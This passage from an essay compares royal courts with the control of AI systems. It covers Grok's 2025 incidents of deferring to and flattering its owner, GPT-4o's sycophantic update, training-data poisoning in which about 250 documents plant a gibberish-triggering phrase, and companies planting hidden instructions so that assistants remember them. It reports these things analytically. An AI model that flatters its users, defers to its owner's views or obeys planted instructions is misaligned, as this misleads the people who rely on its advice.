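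### What the controllers of a dominant AI could give away

In arrangement 1, groups would compete for whatever the AI's controllers could allocate as they liked. The more the controllers could allocate this way, the more others would spend on seeking their favour. Suppose the controllers had computing power worth 1,000 to five equal groups of companies. If they sold nine-tenths of it at a published price and gave away the rest as they chose, the groups would together spend 80 on seeking their favour. If they gave it all away as they chose, the groups would spend 800.

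Competition between AI developers limits how much a company loses by falling out of favour with one of them. If the best model is worth 100 to a company and the next best is worth 80, the company loses only 20, and five companies would spend 16 between them to avoid that loss. With a dominant AI there would be no good substitute, so each company could lose nearly all of the 100, and the five might spend 80 between them.

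If everyone could have ordinary access to the AI, companies would have little reason to fight over it. They would probably compete hardest for things that lose their value when everyone has them, such as an exclusive licence.

In the basic model, groups wouldn't spend less on lobbying in total if AI made it cheaper. If software wrote petitions at a tenth of the cost, each group would send ten times as many, so the groups would spend as much as before and the controllers would have ten times as much to read.

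In arrangement 2, where the AI itself makes the decisions, competition could waste more than it did at court. A king noticed some gifts and forgot others, but an AI could compare every offer exactly and always choose the highest. The rivals would then use up the whole value of the prize in competing for it. But an AI might be able to keep a promise that Milgrom and Roberts' manager would break. It could follow a fixed rule for allocating computing power, and outsiders could check that it did. That would work only if nobody could easily change the rule, and even then people would compete to write it.

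## Competition to shape an AI's rules, training and information

Outsiders and insiders can influence an AI at five points. The first is the model specification, the developer's written statement of how the model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. The second is training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text and from feedback on its answers. The third is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The fourth is the usage terms, the part of a customer's contract that limits how the customer may use the model. The last is whatever the model reads while it works, such as web pages and emails.

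| Point of influence | Who controls it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | The developer | The published text, but usually not the arguments over it |
| Training data and feedback | The developer, and indirectly anyone whose writing it collects | Very little |
| Standing instructions | The developer and any company that builds a product on the model | Only what these companies publish or users manage to extract |
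| Usage terms | The developer, after negotiation with its largest customers | The standard terms, but rarely a special contract |
| Material the model reads | Whoever publishes or sends it | The pages themselves, but seldom their effect on an answer |

Lerma courted the king while he was still a young prince, which was a little like influencing a model's training. Once the prince was king, Lerma summarised reports for him, which was like choosing what a model reads.

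### Three incidents with Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network, X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's standing instructions on X, and it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. One user had only asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

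xAI then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted that someone had bypassed its review of such changes (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. According to IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's standing instructions so that the public could comment on every change. Renée DiResta thought this might be useful or might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She also wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand because of a news story or an executive's decision.

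People noticed the May change because it was clumsy. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, far fewer users would have seen anything odd.

In July, the published instructions were a poor guide to what Grok did. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and its visible reasoning included the remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model looked up Grok's own past statements and answered "Palestine". Other users found that it also consulted Musk's posts about abortion and immigration, according to The Decoder (2025).

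Grok's standing instructions did not mention Musk, and they required it to look for sources that represented all sides. Willison guessed that Grok had inferred that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so looked to Musk when asked for its own opinion. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. It added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

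A second repair, quoted by Willison (2025) in a follow-up post, was a new instruction telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Grok had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The people who spread the meme influenced the model, probably without intending to.

In November Grok called Musk the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. In another post, since deleted, it said it would vaporise Slovakia to save Musk's brain. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with carefully chosen questions. That doesn't explain all of these responses, because many of the questions were open-ended, according to The Daily Beast.

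Musk has openly tried to make Grok an opponent of what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy (The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*). But the July episode suggests that an owner may not need to ask a model to defer to him. Courtiers often guessed what the king wanted to hear, and a model that has information about who owns it can apparently do something similar.

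### The US government as a customer

A large customer can influence a model by refusing to buy it. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of a dogma that the models must not favour. A developer may build in a political judgement only if users ask for it or can readily see it. Developers can meet this requirement by disclosing their standing instructions, specifications or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because a developer broke the rules, the developer may have to pay for the model's removal.

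Anyone can read the order, so it is far more visible than the May change to Grok. The disclosure rule also seems sensible, since a buyer should know what instructions a model has received. The demand for neutrality is harder to apply because someone in the government has to decide which answers are neutral, and the order's example of a dogma comes from the president's political opponents.

The order does not cover private customers, but it may affect them, because a developer might find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for the federal government.

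### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk over a disagreement about usage terms. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

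In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a risk to national security or treat it as essential to national security and compel its help under the Defense Production Act. The California court later observed that these two positions were hard to reconcile.

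Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, described Anthropic as a "hostile party". On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

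Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence in the California case does not support this for a model already in use. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, alter the model or shut it down, and it had no technical way to enforce its terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the government then changed its argument, saying its real concern was that Anthropic could modify each new version before delivering it.

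This second worry is more reasonable, because whoever trains a model decides what it will refuse to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix this. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. If the worry justified excluding Anthropic, it would seem to justify excluding its competitors too.

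The Pentagon acted under two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. They disagreed:

- On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. It cancelled one of the two designations and blocked the ban across the government. A government appeal was still open in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.
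- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports its finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November Morse thought they would probably do so, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit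 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Both sides had a fair point about who should decide. Hegseth said that no supplier would "hold any veto power" over the military, and few people would want a company to choose a country's wars. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A general making that call would be much like a petitioner at the privy chamber door. But a supplier can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and the customer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

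Competition between developers had helped organisations without access to Mythos. It also strengthened the Pentagon in this dispute, because Hegseth could say that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A developer with a dominant AI would be harder to replace, so it could insist on its terms unless the government took control of it.

Newspapers covered the quarrel as it happened, but the emails and draft terms mostly came out because Anthropic sued. If the company had quietly agreed, the public might never have learned which limits it had dropped.

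### Consultation on the written rules

Developers have begun to ask outsiders what a model specification should contain. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, for which more than 1,000 people around the world judged possible answers to contested questions. The company compared their preferences with its specification, then adopted some of the resulting proposals for changes and rejected others. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude on Claude's specification, which it calls a constitution and published in January 2026.

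In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Critics therefore have a chance to object before Microsoft trains a model on the code.

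These consultations are much more open than a talk with the king in his private rooms, but they give nobody outside the company a vote. The company chooses whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to accept. A survey of 1,000 people can't represent every country or religion well. To judge whether a consultation mattered, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned beforehand and which objections changed those plans.

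Even a good specification does not ensure that a model will follow it. The developer still has to train the model to do so, and the people who choose the training examples may interpret a vague sentence as they like. In the July episode, Grok looked up its owner's opinion despite a written instruction to consider all sides.

### Propaganda and marketing written for AI

People who cannot negotiate with a developer can still publish material for its models to read. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so one plausible purpose is to fill search results and training data.

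Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), and these repeated false claims in only 5% of answers. They cited the network's sites in 8% of answers, sometimes to say that the claims were false.

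The studies used different questions, so neither figure refutes the other. Alyukov and colleagues found that the network's sites appeared mostly when a question was so narrow that few reliable sources had covered it. This suggests that such propaganda has the most influence on obscure subjects. A false story about a minor official would be more likely to appear in an AI's answers than one about a famous war.

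A small amount of training text can change a model's behavior if someone designs it to. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. Roughly the same number worked on small models and on one more than 20 times larger, despite the larger model's having been trained on far more text. But gibberish is a simple effect, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's politics. The largest model tested was also small by current standards.

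Companies have more ordinary motives. Many now adapt their web pages so that AI systems will mention them, much as they adapted them for search engines. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found in *GEO* that rewriting a page could increase its prominence in AI answers by up to 40%. If every competitor did the same, much of the advantage would presumably disappear, because an answer has room for only a few names. Like the factions that spend heavily, the companies would end up with the same chances as before.

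In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had used more than 50 hidden instructions to try to make AI assistants remember a business as a trusted source. The researchers counted attempts, and far fewer may have succeeded. The instructions resemble the bribes that Fowler took in Edward VI's privy chamber, except that the assistant gets nothing and its user may never find out.

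### What is scarce when an AI can hear everyone

Most of these attempts would have been pointless at a royal court because the king would not have had time to read the material. An AI could read all of it, so petitioners would compete less for its time and more over what it may do for them, whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and how much weight it gives their evidence and interests.

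Suppose a dominant AI made the decisions itself, as in arrangement 2, and had 10,000 housing grants to give to a million applicants. It could read every application with equal care, so a family from Norfolk would no longer need a friend at court to get a hearing. That would be an improvement, since some people lost out at court only because nobody carried their petition in, but 990,000 applicants would still get nothing.

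Equal hearing would also need a definition. If the AI gave every letter the same weight, a company whose software wrote 1,000 letters would count as much as 1,000 people. If it gave every person the same weight, someone would have to decide who counted as a person and check their identity, and whoever did this would become a gatekeeper. The AI would also need a rule for comparing a large family's needs with a sick person's. Builders, charities and local councils would have good reason to try to influence that rule.

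As a rough guide, the contest model suggests that moving competition from individual decisions to the rule behind them would not reduce influence costs. Suppose five equal groups compete separately for the right to award each of 10,000 grants, and each grant is worth 1. Together they would spend 0.8 on each grant, or 8,000 in total. If they instead competed once to write the rule that allocated all the grants, the prize would be worth 10,000 and they would again spend 8,000.

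People would put less into competing over a rule that could not favour particular groups. A builder, for example, has less to gain from a formula based on income and family size than from a clause that gives his own tenants priority. People can also debate a general rule in public before it takes effect, which they could not do with a favour requested privately from Henry VIII. Giving everyone an equal hearing would probably end the competition for the AI's attention, but much of the court politics would move to influencing whoever writes the rules. Whether that would be better depends on how general the rules are and how hard they are to change quietly.

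Written rules that look fair would still need checking. Outsiders could send an AI the same application under thousands of different names and see whether the answers changed, much as Willison got a different kind of answer from Grok by changing a few words. Nobody could have tested Louis XIV this way. But the testers would need permission to use the AI, and its controllers might refuse.

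## How information was distorted on its way to the ruler

Louis XIV had trouble checking what people reported to him. If a governor wrote that his province was calm, the king could send someone to look, but that person might have his own reasons to lie. The result was information distortion, a systematic difference between the truth and what the decision-maker is told, caused by the interests of those who report.

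### Han Fei's advice to rulers

Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BCE, thought a ruler's own ministers were the people most likely to deceive him. He belonged to the ruling family of Han, a small state next to the much stronger Qin. According to Watson's *Han Feizi*, he stuttered badly, so he sent the king of Han written advice, which the king ignored. The king of Qin admired his essays. But when Han Fei came to Qin as an envoy, the minister Li Si persuaded the king to have him investigated. Han Fei could not reach the king to defend himself, and in 233 BCE he drank poison that Li Si had sent to his prison.

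Han Fei describes five ways ministers can block a ruler: shutting him out, taking control of the state's wealth, issuing orders as they please, doing good deeds in their own names, and building up cliques. Shutting him out cuts off information most directly, and cliques make this easier because their members cover up one another's faults. The other three mostly take away his means of acting on what he learns. Goldin (2013), in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Han Fei, quotes the example of Tian Chang, a minister who handed out titles and gave people grain in oversized measures. His lord lost control of rewards and was assassinated.

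Han Fei advised the ruler to hide his opinions, because if he reveals what he wants, "his ministers will put on the mask that pleases him". He therefore told the ruler to speak last, and even to sleep alone in case he mutters his plans in a dream. He also advised him to give each office to one man and keep the officials from talking to each other.

The ruler then has to compare words with results. He waits for a minister to offer, say, to repair a bridge by a certain date at a certain cost. He gives the minister the job and rewards him only if he does exactly what he promised. Han Fei wanted ministers punished for delivering more than they had promised as well as for delivering less. He told of a marquis who fell asleep drunk and woke to find that the keeper of his hat had covered him with a robe. The marquis punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat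 for exceeding his.

Goldin points out that under this method, ministers set the agenda if the ruler waits for their proposals. Perhaps none of them will offer to solve a problem unless he would profit from it. The method also depends on results that the ruler can see. He can inspect a bridge, but he can't easily tell whether a general's 60,000 extra soldiers prevented an invasion.

Han Fei's advice to ministers contradicted his advice to rulers. In a chapter on persuasion, he told ministers to praise people who behaved like the ruler and to avoid reminding the ruler of his failures. Some scholars conclude from the contradiction that one man could not have written the whole book. Goldin thinks Han Fei changed his advice to suit his audience, because he always assumed that rulers and ministers were enemies.

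The same chapter explains why telling the truth may not help. A rich man's wall was damaged, and both his son and a neighbour warned him that thieves would get in. After a burglary, the family thought the son very wise and suspected the neighbour.

### Advisers who want something different

The rich man's family judged the warnings by what each speaker stood to gain. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an adviser can communicate when the listener judges advice this way. In the model, the adviser knows the truth, the ruler knows how the adviser's interests differ from his own, and sending a message brings no direct reward or penalty. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

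Suppose a king needs somewhere between 0 and 100 regiments to defend a border, with every number equally likely. His general knows the right number but always wants 10 more. If the king believed exact reports, the general would add 10 to each one. If the king then subtracted 10, the general would add 20, and soon the king could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the general says only "small threat" when the king needs fewer than 30 regiments and "large threat" otherwise. The king then sends the average number needed in each case, 15 or 65. When the king needs exactly 30, the general wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the king needs fewer, the general prefers 15, and if the king needs more, the general prefers 65, so the general has no reason to lie.

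In this example, the general can use *n* different grades of threat only if

2*n*(*n* − 1) × *gap* < 100

where *gap* is the number of extra regiments he wants. With a gap of 10 he can use two grades, and with a gap of 2 he can use five. Once the gap reaches 25, the king learns nothing at all from him. Before the general learns the true number, both men would prefer the finest scale that works, because the coarse reports hurt them both.

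The king does better in this model than he would at most real courts, since he knows exactly what his general wants. A king who had to guess what his general wanted might believe an exaggeration or ignore a real emergency.

### Yes-men

Advisers may distort their reports even if they don't care what the ruler decides. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen when a boss judges his subordinates by his own opinion because he has no better standard.

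Suppose a king asks an official how much grain is in a distant granary. Nobody will check the report later, so the king rewards the official for coming close to the king's own rough estimate. The official counts 60,000 sacks. If he has no idea what the king thinks, 60,000 is also his best guess at the king's estimate, so he reports it. But if a chamberlain tells him that the king expects 100,000, he will report 100,000, and next year he may not bother to count. The king then learns nothing about the granary, but probably becomes more confident in his estimate.

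A king who wants good estimates should keep his own opinion secret for as long as possible and stop his officials from conferring, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains. Han Fei recommended both more than 2,000 years earlier. Bosses often do the opposite. *Why Yes Men* suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors will judge them by whether their staff agree with them. A king has no superior, so dominance seems the better explanation.

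Stronger rewards can make the problem worse. In Prendergast's model, a firm may do better without incentive pay because its workers then have less reason to tell the boss what he already believes, though they may also work less hard. This is a reason not to use Han Fei's strict rewards and punishments where the ruler can't observe results. According to Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, competition for promotion can also lead workers to tell a supervisor what he already believes, when he starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. AI models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

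### Bad news that passes through four officials

A long chain of cautious officials can hide most bad news even if each of them is fairly honest. Suppose a revolt breaks out in a province, and the news has to pass a magistrate, a prefect, a governor and a minister. Each suppresses it with probability 0.3. The chance that the king hears about it is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

If the king thought at first that a revolt was as likely as not, he should not find silence very reassuring. He would hear nothing 76% of the time if there was a revolt, and always if there was none. The probability of a revolt, given silence, is therefore

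(0.5 × 0.76)/(0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

If the ruler hears nothing, he should lower his estimate of the chance of a revolt only from 50% to 43%. If he started to execute the bearers of bad news and each official became 50% likely to suppress it, he would hear of a revolt only 6% of the time. Hearing nothing would then leave his estimate at 48%, close to the 50% he would have had with no officials.

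A second chain of four officials, independent of the first, would raise the king's chance of hearing about a revolt from 24% to 42%. But if one man decided whether the king should hear about revolts, as a favourite who summarised every report might, a second chain that ended with him would add nothing. Shortening the chain would help much more than adding another one. A single official who wrote directly to the king, and was just as likely to keep quiet as each official in the chain, would get the news through 70% of the time. Two such officials writing independently would get it through 91% of the time.

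### The Qing emperors' private letters

China's Qing emperors shortened the chain in roughly this way. An ordinary report from a province passed through offices in the capital, where officials checked it, summarised it and drafted a reply for the emperor to approve. Many people could read it on the way. In the 1690s the Kangxi emperor began to let a few trusted men write to him privately. They included the managers of the imperial silk works in Nanjing and Suzhou, who told him about rice prices, the weather and the conduct of local officials.

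His son, the Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, gave more than a thousand officials the right to send these "palace memorials". They came in locked boxes to which only the emperor and the sender had keys. The emperor wrote comments on each report in red ink and sent it back, and the sender later had to return it to the palace. An official could not be sure what his colleagues had written about the same harvest or scandal, so lying was riskier than in an open report.

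The letters still contained only what their writers chose to include. Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) studies a case from 1768, when rumours spread through eastern China that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by cutting off the ends of men's braids. Crowds attacked beggars and wandering monks. Magistrates who investigated mostly found the accusations groundless, and the governors above them did not tell the emperor, who learned about the rumours from other sources. His dynasty required Chinese men to wear the braid as a sign of submission, so he suspected a plot against the throne.

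He then made his suspicion clear to the governors. Funihan, the governor of Shandong, sent him confessions that named master sorcerers in the south. The emperor scolded the southern governors for hiding such crimes, and more arrests followed. Some provinces reported elaborate searches that found nobody important. When the emperor's senior ministers questioned the prisoners directly, they found that the confessions were unreliable and that officials had obtained them by torture. The emperor called off the hunt that autumn and demoted Funihan. Kuhn found no evidence that the plot had existed.

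The emperor was misinformed in two ways. At first the governors hid a real panic from him. Later, after he had shown what he believed, some of them invented evidence for it. The example of the four officials does not cover this second problem, because nobody in it makes up bad news. Hiding the panic did less harm than inventing evidence, since the magistrates who dismissed the accusations had judged the facts correctly. The private letters did not prevent the inventions and may have encouraged them, because each governor could tell from the emperor's comments what the emperor wanted to find. The emperor discovered the truth only when people close to him examined the prisoners themselves instead of relying on reports.

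Kuhn also thinks the emperor welcomed the case as a chance to frighten officials who had grown comfortable with routine. The officials could hardly refuse an order to hunt sorcerers, but they could pretend to be working hard at it. This fits Duindam's view that Chinese officials were strong as a group.

### Grain reports before China's Great Famine

The most destructive case of false reporting to a ruler probably came in 1958, when Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and turn its farms into huge communes. Local leaders competed to announce record harvests. Some had peasants move rice plants from several fields into one to impress visitors. In August Mao toured Xushui county, where the leaders promised an enormous crop, and he asked them what they would do with so much grain.

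The government announced a national harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and later revised the figure to 200 million. Modest exaggerations at each level of government could have produced a gap this large. If a report passed through five levels and each added about 13%, a harvest of 200 million tonnes would be reported as nearly 370 million.

The state then took grain as if the surplus existed. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the government collected around 40% of it, though it sold some back to villages. Most estimates of the famine's death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

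*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), by James Kung and Shuo Chen, examined why some provinces suffered more than others by comparing their leaders' ranks in the Communist Party. Some leaders were full members of its Central Committee and had little hope of rising further. Others were alternate members, who could not vote and badly wanted to become full members. Excess grain collection was about 3% higher under alternate members, and this difference was associated with roughly one extra death a year for every 1,000 people. The result suggests that ambition mattered, as the yes-men models predict, but the study did not measure how much leaders lied.

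False reports were not the only cause of the famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that more people died in places that produced more food per person. They attribute this to the government's grain collection targets, which were based largely on past harvests and could not be adjusted quickly, so a productive county whose harvest failed lost far too much of its grain. They estimate that this rigidity accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. Even honest officials would have struggled to get new figures to Beijing and new targets back in time.

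### Autocracies' growth figures

Satellites offer a way to check the economic growth that governments report. Places usually get brighter at night as their economies grow, and governments have trouble faking the light. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' official growth with changes in their brightness. For the same increase in brightness, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and he estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

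Official figures for an economy that grew by 2% a year would therefore show growth of 2.7%. Over 21 years, the economy would appear to have grown by 75% instead of 52%. Martinez said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 were democracies according to official figures. After his correction, ten were.

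In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an early version of the study, Martinez (2017) examined whether autocracies get less light from the same growth, for example because they have different industries or fewer people with electricity, and found that such differences could not explain the gap. The gap was also larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become too rich for certain kinds of foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate growth at those times, whereas a difference in street lighting would not change with them.

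Martinez found the exaggeration mainly in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't verify. There is little sign of it in foreign trade figures, because the other country keeps its own records. Someone who wants to deceive a ruler would presumably also lie mainly about things the ruler can't check.

The study measures what governments report publicly, so it doesn't show that rulers are misinformed. A dictator may privately keep accurate figures. But he may be deceived too if his ministries use the published figures to plan their budgets, or if provincial officials inflated the growth figures before he saw them.

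An AI in the ruler's place (arrangement 2) would not need officials to pass news upward, which would remove much of the loss in the example of the four officials. But the magistrate who wrote the first report could still lie about anything that satellite images don't show, such as whether people were planning a revolt.

### When rival advisers help

A ruler who can't check a report himself can ask someone whose interests oppose those of the person who made it. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in *Advocates* (1999) why two partisans may serve him better than one neutral investigator. In their model, the ruler can't see how hard anyone works and can reward people only according to the decision he makes.

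Suppose a king could attack a neighbour, pay him for peace or do nothing. He will do nothing unless he sees evidence for attacking or for paying, and if he sees evidence for both, it cancels out. An investigator can search for either kind of evidence. Each search costs the investigator 20 and succeeds 40% of the time. The king promises the investigator 100 if the investigation leads him to attack or pay.

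| Who investigates | What a search adds to the chance of a reward | Worth | Cost | Does he search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral investigator, first side | 40 points | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| The same investigator, second side | 8 points | 8 | 20 | No |
| Advocate for war | 24 points | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| Advocate for paying | 24 points | 24 | 20 | Yes |

The neutral investigator gains little from a second search because it may cancel what he found in the first. If he does both, exactly one succeeds 48% of the time, only 8 points more than if he does one, so he searches one side and stops. The king rewards an advocate only if the advocate's own side wins. This happens when the advocate finds evidence and his rival does not, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. That chance is enough to make both advocates search, so the king learns more from them than from the neutral investigator. Each advocate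 also has a reason to expose the other's tricks.

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied two experts who both know the truth and advise a ruler one after the other. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, the ruler always gains by asking both. In the border example, the king could also ask his treasurer, who wants 10 regiments fewer than the king needs. When a treasurer who hates paying for soldiers admits that the threat is large, the king has good reason to believe him. If the experts can also answer each other in a longer debate, the ruler may learn the whole truth.

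If both experts lean the same way, the ruler gains nothing by adding the more biased one. A second general who wanted 20 extra regiments would tell the king nothing useful that the first could not. Shared bias can be hard to notice at court, because two ministers who hate each other may both want to hide corruption in the tax office from the king. Advisers with opposed interests would have a similar weakness if they got their facts from the same clerk.

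Advisers may also collude. The advocates above each expect a net gain of only 4 from searching. If they agreed that only one would search and that they would split the reward, they would gain 20 between them instead of 8. They would need to trust each other, which Han Fei's rule against officials talking to each other was meant to make difficult. But a king who kept his ministers apart would lose the chance to hear them argue, and that is what makes Krishna and Morgan's debate valuable.

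Fear of punishment distorts information the most, because it gives even bitter rivals the same reason to keep quiet. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Peng had the rank, the access and some of the facts that a rival adviser needs to be useful. Mao circulated the letter among senior party leaders, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts. Provincial leaders who might have corrected their grain figures before the worst year of the famine now had a strong reason to defend them.

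## Flattery and filtering when AI advises the powerful

Peng Dehuai lost his post for telling Mao something Mao did not want to hear. An AI adviser, as in arrangement 3, would have no post to lose. It could read every provincial report, including those a minister would have left out of his summary. A ruler could ask it in private, again and again, whether his finance minister was lying, and it would neither take offence nor warn the minister.

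But the ruler would depend on the people who trained the adviser. Even honest developers can end up with a flatterer, because a model learns to give the kind of answer that scored well in training.

### How approval ratings produce flattery

Developers train chatbots partly by trial and error. The model writes answers, an automated system scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually combines several things, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Users often like answers that agree with them.

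Suppose a president asks whether his tax plan will work. An honest answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of *w* in the total and approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher when

*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

This is true if *w* is above 0.5. At 0.6 the honest answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.72, and at 0.4 it scores lower, 0.70 to 0.78. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so a modest change in the weights could turn a candid model into a sycophantic one, even if nobody wanted that. As in Prendergast's model of yes-men, the problem arises because the person who receives the advice also grades it.

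OpenAI made a change of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave more detail, reporting that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

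Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company overruled them because its automated tests looked good and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then. Afterwards it promised to add one and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

OpenAI discovered its mistake within days, partly because so many people were using the model. A ruler's private AI adviser might have only one user, and he probably wouldn't complain that it agreed with him too much.

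### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy persisted after that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of the writers that they were not at fault.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that didn't flatter. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A president who discussed a dispute with a neighbouring country with a flattering chatbot might be slower to compromise, though a government usually has diplomats who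 would object.

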